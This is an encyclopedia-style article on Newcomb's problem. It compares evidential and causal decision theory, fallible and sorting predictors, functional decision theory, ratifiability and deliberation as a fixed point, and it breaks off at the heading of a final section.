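# Newcomb problems with fallible predictors, and choices that depend on expecting to make them

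## Newcomb's problem and two ways to value an act

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a person should choose given what they believe and want. A predictor forecasts which of two options someone will take and sets the prizes according to the forecast. The person then chooses, knowing how the prizes depend on the forecast. Two principles of good choice that both seem like common sense favour different options. Philosophers also use the term "Newcomb problems" for a wider family of cases. In each of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an inferior act correlates with a good state that the act does nothing to bring about.

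The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle around 1960, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Nozick had heard it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and wrote about it in his dissertation before turning it into an article. The *Journal of Philosophy* called the reaction "Newcombmania."

### The boxes

A chooser faces two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take the second box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast the choice, putting the million in the second box if it forecast one-boxing and leaving the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Nothing the chooser does now can change the contents. To keep the chooser from getting around the prediction by tossing a coin, Nozick added that the predictor also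 leaves the second box empty if it expects a coin toss.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Most retellings make the $1,000 box transparent. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's version, though the difference doesn't affect the problem's structure. Nozick also gave no figure for the predictor's reliability, only "enormous confidence" in it, which Schmidtz and Wright turn into 90 percent. The predictor's accuracy, r, is the probability that the forecast is right given the act the chooser takes, so on their figure r = 0.9 for both acts. If 90 percent of the people whom the predictor expected to one-box did so, r would not necessarily be 0.9, because that percentage is conditional on the forecast rather than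 on the act.

### Two arguments

The argument for taking both boxes doesn't use probabilities. If the million is in the box, taking both yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. If the box is empty, taking both yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing. Taking both yields $1,000 more in each case, so it dominates taking one, meaning that it does better in every possible state of the world.

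A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates the same thought with an imagined friend who helped to fill the boxes and can signal which choice would leave the chooser better off. The friend will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. Since the chooser already knows this, they don't need to wait for the signal, or even to have such a friend.

Dominance arguments can go badly wrong, though. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as unrelated to studying. In the textbook chapter's example, passing is worth 5 to her without studying and 1 with it, and failing is worth −2 without studying and −8 with it. Not studying is better whether she passes or fails. But if studying raises her chance of passing from 20 to 90 percent, it has an average value of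 0.1, against −0.6 for not studying. An advocate of taking both boxes therefore has to explain why Newcomb's chooser is not in the student's position.

One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. They conclude that someone who wants money and knows this should take one box.

### The two formulas

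Both arguments can be made exact. A credence is a person's degree of belief, given as a probability from 0 to 1. Utility is a number for how much the person values an outcome. In Newcomb's problem, it is simplest to let utility equal dollars. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The dispute is over which probabilities to use.

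Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the credence that the chooser would have in each state on learning that they take the act:

EDT value of A = Σ P(S given A) × U(A and S)

The sum runs over the possible states S. Richard Jeffrey worked out this theory in the 1960s, partly to handle cases like the student's, in which the likelihood of a state depends on the act. For Newcomb's problem with r = 0.9 the sums are:

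- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

One box wins by $799,000, and it goes on winning at any accuracy more than a sliver above one half.

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the chooser's present credence in each state, without updating it on the act, and admits only states that the act cannot influence:

CDT value of A = Σ P(S) × U(A and S)

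The forecast is such a state, because the predictor made it before the choice. Let q be the chooser's credence that the forecast was one-boxing. Then:

- One box: q × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Under the causal formula, taking both boxes has an expected value $1,000 higher than taking one, whatever q is, so a chooser should take both whether she is almost sure the box is full or almost sure it is empty. In the student's case, the formula doesn't allow "pass" and "fail" as states, because studying influences whether she passes. She therefore can't use it to justify staying in bed.

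The causal theorist's argument depends on the restriction to states that the chooser cannot influence. Schmidtz and Wright redraw the table with "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" as its columns. One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or $0, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither act dominates. Assigning probability 0.9 to the first column for both acts gives the evidential figures again, apparently without any conditional probabilities. But the chooser influences whether the predictor is right. If the forecast was one-boxing, taking both boxes makes it wrong. The causal theorist therefore rejects these columns but accepts "forecast one box" and "forecast two boxes", which the chooser cannot influence.

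### Evidence and influence

The idea behind the causal formula goes back to a letter Robert Stalnaker wrote in May 1972, later published as *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker 1980). He proposed weighting outcomes by the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, S would come about" instead of the probability of S given A. An act can be evidence for a welcome state without contributing to it, and Stalnaker wrote that "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" to perform the act. He accepted the odd-looking consequence that someone who has taken both boxes should bet that they missed the million, yet not wish they had chosen otherwise. The other choice would have changed the fair odds for that bet without changing whether the million was in the box.

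Medical cases make this position attractive. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a gene causes both cancer and the urge to smoke. Smoking is worth 1 to someone and avoiding cancer is worth 10. Their credence in getting cancer is 0.8 given that they smoke and 0.2 given that they do not. In the textbook chapter's arithmetic, the evidential value of smoking is −7 and of abstaining −2, so a follower of EDT gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news. Under CDT smoking is better by 1, since the choice cannot change whether they have the gene. Defenders of EDT answer that a realistic smoker would notice the urge. Once they have taken the urge into account, smoking gives them no further evidence about the gene, and EDT favours smoking too. This answer, known as the tickle defence, requires choosers to have that much insight into their own motives, and a predictor who knows them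 better than they know themselves would undermine it.

One argument against CDT is that one-boxers win more money. Schmidtz and Wright's one-boxers, for example, average $900,000. Causal theorists reply that the two-boxers who left with $1,000 could never have won the million, so their low winnings don't show that they chose badly. How well each rule pays also depends on what the predictor can detect. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, imagines an official who could make a whole population follow one rule. CDT would pay better on average only if moving everyone from EDT to CDT raised the chance of a two-box forecast by less than the small prize divided by the large one, which is one in a thousand in Newcomb's problem. CDT would earn the population more if the predictor used only age and education, because the change of rule would not affect the forecasts,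 but EDT would earn more if the predictor could detect the rule itself.

People may favour one-boxing largely because they doubt the set-up. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no influence on the contents, and one box if they could not rule out an influence. A causal theorist can agree with them, because Stalnaker's formula also applies when a chooser is unsure whether a correlation is causal. At r = 0.9, one-boxing is better by $799,000 if the choice influences the contents and worse by $1,000 if it does not, so CDT recommends one-boxing when the credence in influence is above 1 in 800. Few people who imagine themselves in front of the boxes can be that sure their choice has no influence, so an intuition in favour of one-boxing is weak evidence against CDT.

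Philosophers disagree about how many boxes to take. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 39 percent of 1,071 respondents accepted or leaned toward taking two boxes, 31 percent accepted or leaned toward taking one, and 31 percent gave some other answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, CDT is the prevailing view among theorists who distinguish the two rules.

A third approach judges the policy or algorithm behind a choice rather than the single act. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets out a version in which the chooser treats the decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would yield the best outcome. An accurate predictor has, in effect, a working model of the same function, so the output "one box" goes with a full box, and the chooser takes one box. In the smoking problem, the same chooser smokes, because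 a gene contains no such model.

### When the chooser's own expectation matters

People who deliberate usually have some idea of what they will end up doing. Let t be the chooser's leaning, their current credence that they will take one box. Anyone who trusts the predictor's accuracy should then set their credence in a one-box forecast by their leaning:

q = r × t + (1 − r) × (1 − t)

At r = 0.9, a chooser who is certain of two-boxing has q = 0.1, and the causal values are $100,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. A chooser who is certain of one-boxing has q = 0.9, and the values are $900,000 and $901,000. Two-boxing has the higher causal value for both choosers. This is due to a special feature of Newcomb's payoffs, which is that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever was predicted.

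With different payoffs, CDT's advice can depend on what the chooser expects to do. In an example from the textbook chapter, the chooser may take a transparent box holding £100, a red box or a green box. If the predictor forecasts red, the red box holds £120 and the green £130. If the predictor forecasts green, the red box holds £90 and the green £70. If the predictor forecasts the transparent box, the red and green boxes hold £100 each. When the chooser gives the three forecasts equal credence, red has the highest causal value, about £103. But a chooser who has settled on red should expect that the predictor foresaw it, and then green is worth £130 and red only £120. Settling on green makes the transparent box look best. An act is ratifiable if no alternative looks better once the chooser is sure of doing it. Only taking the transparent box passes this test, since all three boxes then pay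 £100.

A remedy among the prizes can have the same effect. An antidote is worth taking if the predictor's forecast led to a poisoning and a waste of money if it did not, so its causal value depends on q, which varies with the chooser's leaning. The predictor's accuracy, r, limits how much q can vary. A complete change of mind moves q between 0.1 and 0.9 when r = 0.9, but only between 0.4 and 0.6 when r = 0.6, which may be too little to change which act looks best.

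## How a predictor errs, and how accurate it must be

The evidential case for taking one box needs only a slightly reliable predictor. Let M be the sum that the opaque box may hold and K the sum that the other box certainly holds. Taking one box has an evidential value of r × M. Taking both yields K for certain, plus M if the forecast was wrong, so its value is (1 − r) × M + K. Setting the first above the second and solving for r gives the condition for one box to be better:

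r > 1/2 + K/(2M)

With prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. The threshold rises as the ratio between the prizes shrinks. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román, 2024) uses prizes of $10 and $1, for which the threshold is 0.55. At r = 0.8, taking one box has an expected value of 0.8 × $10 = $8, and taking both has an expected value of 0.2 × $11 + 0.8 × $1 = $3. With a perfect predictor, these values would be $10 and $1. The errors reduce the advantage of one-boxing from $9 to $5 but don't change which choice is recommended.

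Nozick thought people would disagree only if the predictor was almost certain to be right. He presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor's accuracy were only 0.6. At that accuracy, EDT values one box at $600,000 and both at $401,000, so it still favours one box by $199,000. The statistician Neal (2026) disagrees with Nozick in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, and thinks many people would still take one box. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem*, edited by Arif Ahmed, also presents the puzzle with a predictor who is only 60 percent reliable, and describes people as divided over it. If Nozick was right, though, people who take one box when the predictor is nearly perfect are not following EDT, because EDT also recommends one box at 0.6.

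A predictor may also be better at spotting one kind of chooser than the other. Let r1 be its accuracy for people who take one box and r2 its accuracy for people who take both. One-boxers then find the million with probability r1, and two-boxers find it with probability 1 − r2. One box has the higher evidential value when

r1 + r2 − 1 > K/M

The left-hand side is a one-boxer's chance of a full box minus a two-boxer's chance. If the difference is zero, the choice is no evidence about whether the box is full.

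In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people a problem of this kind, in which the first box held 20 points and the second held either 250 or nothing. They told participants that a program from MIT had predicted their choices from their earlier answers. They also said that 92 percent of the people who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, against 17 percent of those who took both. So r1 was 0.92, r2 was 0.83, and the gap between the two groups' chances of finding the 250 points was 0.75, far above the 0.08 needed with these prizes. Taking one box had an expected value of 230 points, and taking both had an expected value of 62.5. Sixty-five percent of the participants took one box. Neal points out that the program did not exist and that the stakes were about a dollar, so the experiment is weak evidence of what people would do for a million.

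### Accuracy and hit rate

The hit rate, the share of forecasts that are correct, can be high even when the gap is zero. Suppose that 99 percent of people take both boxes and the predictor always forecasts two-boxing. Its hit rate is 99 percent, but r1 is 0 and r2 is 1, so the gap is zero. The opaque box is empty whatever anyone does, so a chooser who knows this should take both boxes under EDT as well as CDT.

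In *Newcomb's many problems*, Levi (1975) took the usual phrase "highly accurate" to refer to the hit rate. He concluded that the problem had no determinate solution, because EDT needs the accuracy given each act and a hit rate does not supply it. Neal solves this by stipulating the accuracy given each act, which measures the predictor's skill however many people take one box. Stalnaker recalled in 2018 that he too had first thought of accuracy as a hit rate, and so saw no puzzle in a predictor who was right 90 percent of the time. He assumed that almost everyone would take both boxes, so the predictor could safely predict that for everyone.

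One of Neal's numerical examples shows how far the two measures can differ. A tenth of the population belongs to a group in which 40 percent take one box, and nobody outside the group does, so one-boxers make up 4 percent of the population. A predictor who knows this predicts one-boxing for 94 percent of the group, chosen at random, and two-boxing for everyone else. The table compares this predictor with one who always predicts two-boxing.

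| Predictor | Hit rate | r1 | r2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts two-boxing | 96% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Goes by group | 94% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Only the predictor with the lower hit rate makes forecasts that depend on anything about the chooser. Yet 60 percent of the people it expects to take one box take both. A chooser therefore can't rely on the hit rate, or on the share of one-box forecasts that came true, to learn what their choice reveals about the box.

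In *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant to the paradox. They describe two ways to assign joint probabilities to the act and the prediction. In the first, the predictor's method fixes the probability of each prediction given each act, and the chooser controls only the probability of the act. Taking one box is then better if the method is accurate enough. In the second, the act and the prediction are independent, and taking both boxes is better. The two descriptions contradict each other, so they conclude that the paradox comes from an incomplete specification of the game.

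Neal objects that the second description removes the predictor's skill, which is the whole point of the problem. A causal theorist doesn't need that description. They can accept that the act and the forecast are strongly correlated, and let q, their credence that the predictor forecast one-boxing, rise and fall with their own leaning toward one-boxing, as in the earlier formula. CDT requires only that they hold q fixed when they compare the two acts.

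### Where the errors come from

Two predictors with r = 0.9 can err for different reasons. Suppose first that a predictor always foresees the choice, but a careless assistant, whom Neal mentions in passing, fills the box wrongly one time in ten, for reasons unrelated to the chooser. Accuracy is then 0.9 for both acts and for every person, and nothing choosers know about themselves could lead them to expect a different figure.

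A shrewd judge of character is more likely to be wrong about some people than others. Such a judge may go by someone's manner or first reaction, and so will tend to misjudge people who hide their thoughts or change their minds later. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, suspected that Shafir and Tversky's participants thought the program detected their initial inclinations. If so, the tickle defence would apply, and according to EDT, anyone aware of their own inclination should have taken both boxes. Neal sees little reason to think that the participants believed this about the program.

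Other predictors rely on statistics about how people with certain traits or histories have chosen before, and they err about anyone who chooses differently from most of their group. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, gives the example of a philosopher who has put the problem to generations of students and can guess what the next class will think. A student who knows she is unusual might reasonably doubt that the teacher's record applies to her. In the evidential formula, r has to be the accuracy that the chooser expects in their own case, which may differ from a statistical predictor's average accuracy.

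### A predictor that someone could build

Neal set out to describe a Newcomb problem that could take place today. The participants are ordinary people, including some who think carefully, and some will take one box and others both. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. It examines each participant briefly and harmlessly, makes its forecast and fills the boxes. The participant then enters a room with pencil, paper and ample time, free to reconsider their earlier thinking. Participants know the set-up and have good evidence of the predictor's accuracy. They care only about the money and play only once.

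Two of Neal's conditions concern accuracy. The forecast must be right equally often for people who take one box and people who take both. Nothing else a participant knows, such as where they live or how their deliberation has gone so far, should change their credence that the forecast is right given their act. Neal allows small departures from both conditions, since no real experiment could meet them exactly.

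The predictor sorts people into groups. It might use whether someone was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall and has a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres, which makes 16 groups. The traits don't have to cause the choice. Height, for example, could help because it is a clue to sex. Neal assumes that groups of people differ on average in almost everything, so it would be a strange coincidence if they all took one box equally often.

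A predictor that forecasts whatever most of a person's group does will usually be more accurate for one act than for the other. In one of Neal's examples, 80 percent of people are in a group where 5 percent take one box, and the other 20 percent are in a group where 55 percent do. If the predictor forecasts two-boxing for the first group and one-boxing for the second, its accuracy is 0.733 for one-boxers (r1) and 0.894 for two-boxers (r2). If it also forecasts one-boxing for a random 13.9 percent of the first group, its accuracy is 0.77 for both acts. That is far above the threshold, even though the predictor knows only which group each person is in.

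The predictor also needs to know how each group chooses. Asking people about an imaginary Newcomb problem would not give reliable answers, so Neal's predictor falsely tells a sample of people that they face a real predictor with a certain accuracy, perhaps bribing others to vouch for its record, and observes their choices. If it could not have predicted those choices that accurately, it claims a lower accuracy to a new sample. Once the claimed accuracy matches what it can achieve, the real games can begin, and participants will be right to believe that its accuracy is r. Neal concedes that the claimed and achievable accuracies might match only at 0.5, but sees no reason why people should become harder to predict when they hear of a weaker predictor.

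More traits should improve the forecasts, but 20 yes-or-no traits would make more than a million groups, too many to sample individually. Neal suggests a statistical model in which traits and choices interact only in pairs, which needs 231 parameters. There is a little evidence that traits of this kind help predict choices. Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on participants' earlier answers would have correctly identified 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. The rule would therefore have predicted one-boxing for 70 percent of one-boxers and 29 percent of two-boxers, a gap of 0.41. These figures are probably too high, because they picked the rule using the same 40 people, but the gap is so large that a much worse rule would still be accurate enough.

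### What the chooser knows

If a chooser knows enough about the predictor, her choice can give her no further evidence about what was predicted. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), in which an oracle named Cassandra forecasts the choices of game-show contestants. One contestant says that Cassandra asked her only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy, which she is. Her friends in the audience all favour taking both boxes. She takes both and finds the opaque box empty. The story presents her as a fool, but she could have worked out before choosing that the box was empty. Taking only that box would have left her with nothing, and EDT would have recommended taking both.

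The same holds for anyone who knows both their own group and how the predictor treats it. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 30 percent of the group, the chance of a full box is 0.3 whether the chooser takes one box or two. The predictor can still be accurate across the whole population. Neal therefore suggests that it keep its groups secret, or sort people by features they are unlikely to know about themselves, such as brain volume or gene variants.

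Hoang worked out how much more than the chooser the predictor has to know. In Hoang's model the predictor starts from the same assumptions as the chooser and has all the chooser's data and more. It calculates a probability that the chooser will take one box, and then fills the box with that probability. The chooser has a leaning, t, and some idea of how far the predictor's number may lie from it. Let σ² be the variance of that number from the chooser's point of view. One box has the higher evidential value only if

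K/M ≤ σ²/(t × (1 − t))

The right-hand side is the same gap as before. The chance of a full box is t + σ²/t given one-boxing and t − σ²/(1 − t) given two-boxing, so the difference is σ²/(t × (1 − t)). Suppose the chooser is undecided, with t = 0.5, and thinks the predictor's number is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. Then σ² is 0.01 and the gap is 0.04, which corresponds to r = 0.52. This gap is forty times what the usual prizes require. If the predictor knows nothing the chooser doesn't, σ² is zero and taking both boxes is better.

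Hoang assumes that the predictor has all the information the chooser has. Real choosers know much about themselves that no examination would reveal, and Neal calculated how much this might matter. Suppose a predictor has r = 0.7 and the chooser has no idea which groups favour which act. If she knows she has a trait that 20 percent of people share and the predictor ignores, she should put its accuracy in her own case at about 0.56, because it may have achieved its average accuracy mainly on the other 80 percent. If the trait divides the population in half, she learns nothing about the predictor's accuracy from knowing which half she is in, so the figure stays at 0.7.

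In the least favourable of Neal's calculations, the chooser belongs to a small group and has prior opinions about how each group chooses. She expects the forecast to be right with probability 0.769 if she takes one box and only 0.287 if she takes both. Her probability that the million is there is therefore only 0.056 higher if she takes one box than if she takes both. That difference is still 56 times K/M when the prizes are a million and a thousand dollars, so EDT still favours one box. With Di Lavore and colleagues' prizes of $10 and $1, K/M is 0.1 and EDT would favour taking both. So when one prize is much larger than the other, EDT and CDT can still conflict even if the chooser has a good deal of private knowledge.

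Private coin tosses can remove the gap entirely. Suppose that half the population takes one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, each person using a randomising device. A predictor that could tell the halves apart, but could not foresee the devices' results, would be right 80 percent of the time for each act. But someone who has decided to take one box with probability 0.8 can infer that the box is full. The toss then determines what they take and reveals nothing about the contents. This is a good reason for Nozick's rule against coin tossing, though Neal finds the rule arbitrary.

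### Whether anyone could face the problem

Several philosophers have denied that anyone will ever face Newcomb's problem. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that no conceivable situation satisfies everything people naturally take the puzzle to involve. Ahmed wrote in 2014 that a version with a 90 percent accurate predictor "never has faced and never will face any real person". Maitzen and Wilson go further, arguing that the set-up generates a regress, so no version is well formed, however reliable the predictor is.

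José Luis Bermúdez counts a case as a Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT disagree about it. As Gallow explains his view, they agree in realistic cases, because a chooser can gather all the readily available information about the forecast before acting. The act then provides no further evidence about the forecast, so both theories advise taking both boxes. In 2018, Bermúdez challenged his opponents to describe a Newcomb problem in full and to explain how a rational person could come to have the conditional probabilities it requires.

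Neal offers the sorting predictor as an answer to that challenge. It fully answers Ahmed's charge of science fiction, since it needs only surveys, deception and money, but it answers Bermúdez less completely. Neal's calculations assume a chooser whose ignorance is conveniently symmetrical, and Neal admits that private knowledge is the biggest threat to the scenario. Whether people would see their own acts as evidence is an empirical question that nobody is likely to settle, given the cost. But Bermúdez also needs a strong claim, that a chooser's self-knowledge would remove practically all of the correlation, because with the usual prizes a gap of just over one part in a thousand is enough for EDT and CDT to conflict. People's knowledge of their own motives usually removes less than that.

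Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a Newcomb problem. Gallow notes that the contributors to Ahmed's 2018 collection use the name inconsistently. Reuben Stern, for instance, suggests that people who form an intention to take both boxes should perhaps think of that choice as unpredictable. If they do, EDT agrees with CDT, but under James Joyce's definition they no longer face a Newcomb problem. Gallow adds that this would not settle the dispute between EDT and CDT, because only EDT's advice depends on whether choices are predictable.

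### The impersonal problem

Neal thinks that once people can picture how the predictor works, they will see that they should take both boxes. Neal starts with the smoking case, where nearly everyone accepts the causal answer, and moves through two intermediate cases to Newcomb's problem.

The first changes what the lesion does. The lesion causes cancer and also inclines people towards a way of reasoning that favours smoking. Everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless. No distinctive craving reveals the lesion beforehand, so the decision to smoke is bad news about whether one has it. Neal would still smoke, because abstaining would not remove the lesion. Neal says that anyone who disagrees should explain why the answer changes when the lesion affects reasoning instead of desire.

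Neal calls the second case the impersonal Newcomb problem. The predictor makes one forecast for everybody. It has found out what proportion of a population takes one box, and it fills everyone's opaque box if they are a majority and nobody's if they are not. Participants learn only that the proportion is one of two figures, say 80 percent or 20 percent. A participant who thinks the two equally likely, and considers herself typical, should treat her own choice as a sample of one. If she takes one box, her credence that one-boxers are the majority becomes

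(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, taking both boxes makes her 80 percent confident that the box is empty. The evidential values are $800,000 for one box and $201,000 for both, the same as for an ordinary predictor with r = 0.8. But this predictor doesn't distinguish between people. If most people take one box, it is right about all of them and wrong about everyone else. Her act is evidence only because she doesn't know which forecast it made, whereas the chooser who knows that her predictor always forecasts two-boxing can learn nothing about the box from her own act.

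In this problem, either everyone in a population gets the million or no one does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers in theirs. One-boxers therefore cannot cite their winnings as proof that they chose well, even though each expects to be rich and each two-boxer expects to be poor. Followers of EDT who take one box in the standard problem at r = 0.8 must also take one here, because the calculation is the same. Many people will find that hard to accept, and it is the most persuasive part of Neal's argument.

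In the last step, the predictor again sorts people. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, reading, diet and much else. The predictor somehow has an accuracy of 0.8, perhaps from using library records or bowling scores. Neal thinks that a participant who learned exactly how her background had shaped both her choice and the forecast would clearly see that she should take both boxes. Since this holds for any connection she might discover, she should take both boxes even without knowing what the connection is. Neal suspects that people resist this conclusion because the possible connections are so numerous and obscure. Shafir and Tversky similarly found that some people cooperate in a game when they don't know the other player's move, but would not cooperate if they knew it, whichever move it was.

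Ahmed rejects that kind of inference. He was answering John Pollock, who imagined a predictor that relied on a single gene and argued that anyone who would take both boxes after a genetic test should take both without one. Ahmed replies that the choice is evidence of what is in the box before the test but not after it, so a person may reasonably choose differently in the two cases. Anyone who assumes that this loss of evidence makes no difference is already assuming that EDT is false. This reply is consistent, and Neal has no independent proof against it. One-boxers who rely on winnings rather than on EDT can instead take both boxes in the impersonal problem, where one-boxing never pays better, and one box in the standard problem, where one-boxers on average leave with far more money.

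### Whether the kind of predictor matters

CDT gives the same advice for every predictor that the choice cannot influence, and under EDT only the accuracy expected in one's own case matters. Functional decision theory requires asking how the predictor works, because it counts the forecast as depending on the choice only if something in the predictor follows the chooser's decision procedure.

A predictor might rely only on nationality, in a world where most Scots take one box and most English people take both. However accurate this predictor is, a chooser's way of deciding doesn't change their nationality, so it doesn't affect the prediction. Functional decision theory therefore advises taking both boxes, and a Scot who does so collects $1,001,000. The case is harder when the predictor is a perceptive acquaintance, because a good judge of people may respond a little to how the chooser reasons.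 A predictor that runs a faithful copy of the chooser will reach the same output as the chooser, so the theory advises taking one box. If the chooser could tell whether they were the copy, the theory would instead advise the copy to take one box and the original to take both.

The philosopher William MacAskill objects that the advice must then flip somewhere between a crude predictor and a sophisticated one, although the predictors on either side of that point hardly differ. Defenders of the theory can answer that the flip occurs where the forecast starts to depend on the chooser's reasoning, a difference worth a million dollars to the chooser. Sudden changes in advice are also common in decision theory. EDT's advice flips at r = 0.5005, although a predictor with r = 0.501 does not seem to differ in kind from one with r = 0.5.

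Slight uncertainty about how the predictor works can be enough to favour taking one box. *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (Weber 2016) treats the puzzle as a game in which the chooser thinks the predictor might be able to observe the choice and then change what is in the box. Taking one box is better if the chooser gives this a probability of at least K/M, which is one in a thousand with the usual prizes. CDT agrees, because the choice could then causally affect what is in the box. A follower of functional decision theory could do much the same calculation for the perceptive acquaintance. They would need to be more than 99.9 percent sure that the acquaintance's impression did not depend on their reasoning before taking both boxes.

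### Perfect prediction

The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* describes the infallible predictor as a "limit case" in which two of the four outcomes, leaving with $1,001,000 and leaving with nothing, are impossible. Many proposed solutions concentrate on this case because near-certainty and certainty seem to call for the same decision.

The evidential values support treating a perfect predictor as the limit of increasingly accurate ones. The advantage of taking one box rises smoothly with accuracy, from $799,000 at r = 0.9 to $979,000 at r = 0.99 and $999,000 at r = 1. The effect of private knowledge also fades gradually as r rises. Suppose a chooser belongs to a minority that makes up a fraction s of the people who take a given act. In the worst case, all of the predictor's errors about that act concern this minority, and accuracy within it is 1 − (1 − r)/s. If the minority is one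 in ten, its accuracy could be as low as 0 when r = 0.9, but no lower than 0.9 when r = 0.99 and 0.999 when r = 0.9999. A perfect predictor makes no errors, so nobody can suppose that they are an exception.

The causal argument is harder to extend to a perfect predictor. A causal theorist tells a one-boxer that they would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. With r = 0.9, a tenth of two-boxers leave with that larger sum, $1,001,000, but with r = 1 nobody does. The theorist can still say what would have followed if the chooser had acted differently, but must now explain how the chooser could have done so when the forecast was already made and could not be wrong. According to Wolpert and Benford, some philosophers conclude that a perfect predictor would require the future to cause the past. Nozick excluded backward causation and asked only for high accuracy, so that conclusion cannot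 resolve the problem he posed.

Neal declines to discuss r = 1, because it is hard to see how anyone could be certain that a predictor was perfect. A flawless record would not prove it, or even show that the predictor had studied the people whose choices it foresaw. In Weber's game, the predictor knows how likely the chooser thinks it is that the box's contents can still change. From this it works out what a sensible chooser will do, and it is never wrong. If the chooser's probability is below K/M, the predictor foresees two-boxing and leaves the box empty; if it is higher, the predictor foresees one-boxing and puts in the million.

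## Choosing as a fixed point

With payoffs unlike Newcomb's, CDT's advice can depend on q, the chooser's credence that the predictor forecast a given act. Because q changes as the chooser leans toward an act, the advice can change too, and deliberation can loop.

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes a "Nice Demon" who rewards people for doing what it predicted. Act A pays 1 if the demon forecast A, act B pays 2 if the demon forecast B, and a wrong forecast means no payment. Skyrms's demon never errs, but suppose that r = 0.9. A chooser who starts with a leaning of 0.8 towards A would reason as follows:

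1. The leaning gives a credence that the demon forecast A: q = t × r + (1 − t) × (1 − r) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.
2. This credence gives the causal values: 0.74 × 1 = 0.74 for A and 0.26 × 2 = 0.52 for B.
3. A looks better, so the leaning towards A rises, say to 0.85.
4. The new leaning gives a new credence, q = 0.78, and A's lead grows from 0.22 to 0.34.

The chooser ends up certain of A. At that point q = 0.9, A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 0.2, so the calculation gives them no reason to change. A choice has settled when the loop returns the same leaning that went in, and that leaning is called a fixed point, or equilibrium. A chooser who started at t = 0.5 would settle on B instead, because B is worth 1 and A only 0.5 when q = 0.5.

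The loop holds the predictor's accuracy fixed while the chooser's leaning changes, which is a standard way of revising credences called Jeffrey conditioning. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, calls the result "decision dependence" and argues that it follows from Jeffrey conditioning together with CDT's formula. EDT has no such loop when the accuracy is fixed, because its values use r in place of q and so don't change with the chooser's leaning.

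### Ratifiable acts

Richard Jeffrey came to accept that his own theory, EDT, went wrong in Newcomb's problem. In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, he tried to correct it without adding causal notions. He proposed that people choose only ratifiable acts, judging each act by the credences they expect to have once they have decided on it.

Jeffrey gave no exact definition, so Skyrms supplied one. Let U(B given A) be the causal value of B, calculated with the credences that the chooser would have on learning that they take A. Then A is ratifiable when

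U(A given A) ≥ U(B given A) for every alternative B

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing fails this test, because two-boxing still looks $1,000 better to a chooser who is certain they will one-box. The left-hand side of the condition is EDT's value for A, but the right-hand side is not an evidential value, and calculating it requires a list of states that the chooser cannot influence. Skyrms concludes that ratifiability depends on the causal distinctions Jeffrey had hoped to do without. Anyone who has made those distinctions can use CDT directly.

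Jeffrey's version also ran into counterexamples. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, describes one by Bas van Fraassen. Two prisoners who think alike must each decide whether to inform on the other, and informing is better for each whatever the other does. Either might slip and do the opposite of what they decided, and if one slips, the other probably does too. A prisoner who has firmly decided to inform would still treat her own staying silent as evidence that the other had stayed silent too. Silence therefore has the higher evidential value even after she has decided against it.

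Jeffrey later conceded in *Decision* that ratifiability "proved to break down in certain cases" and questioned whether Newcomb problems are decisions at all. He argued that the correlations in both directions between acts and forecasts are enough to fix the probability of the chooser's own act. Such a chooser is finding out what they will do, whereas in an ordinary decision the probability of an act can change during deliberation.

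### Deliberation as a process

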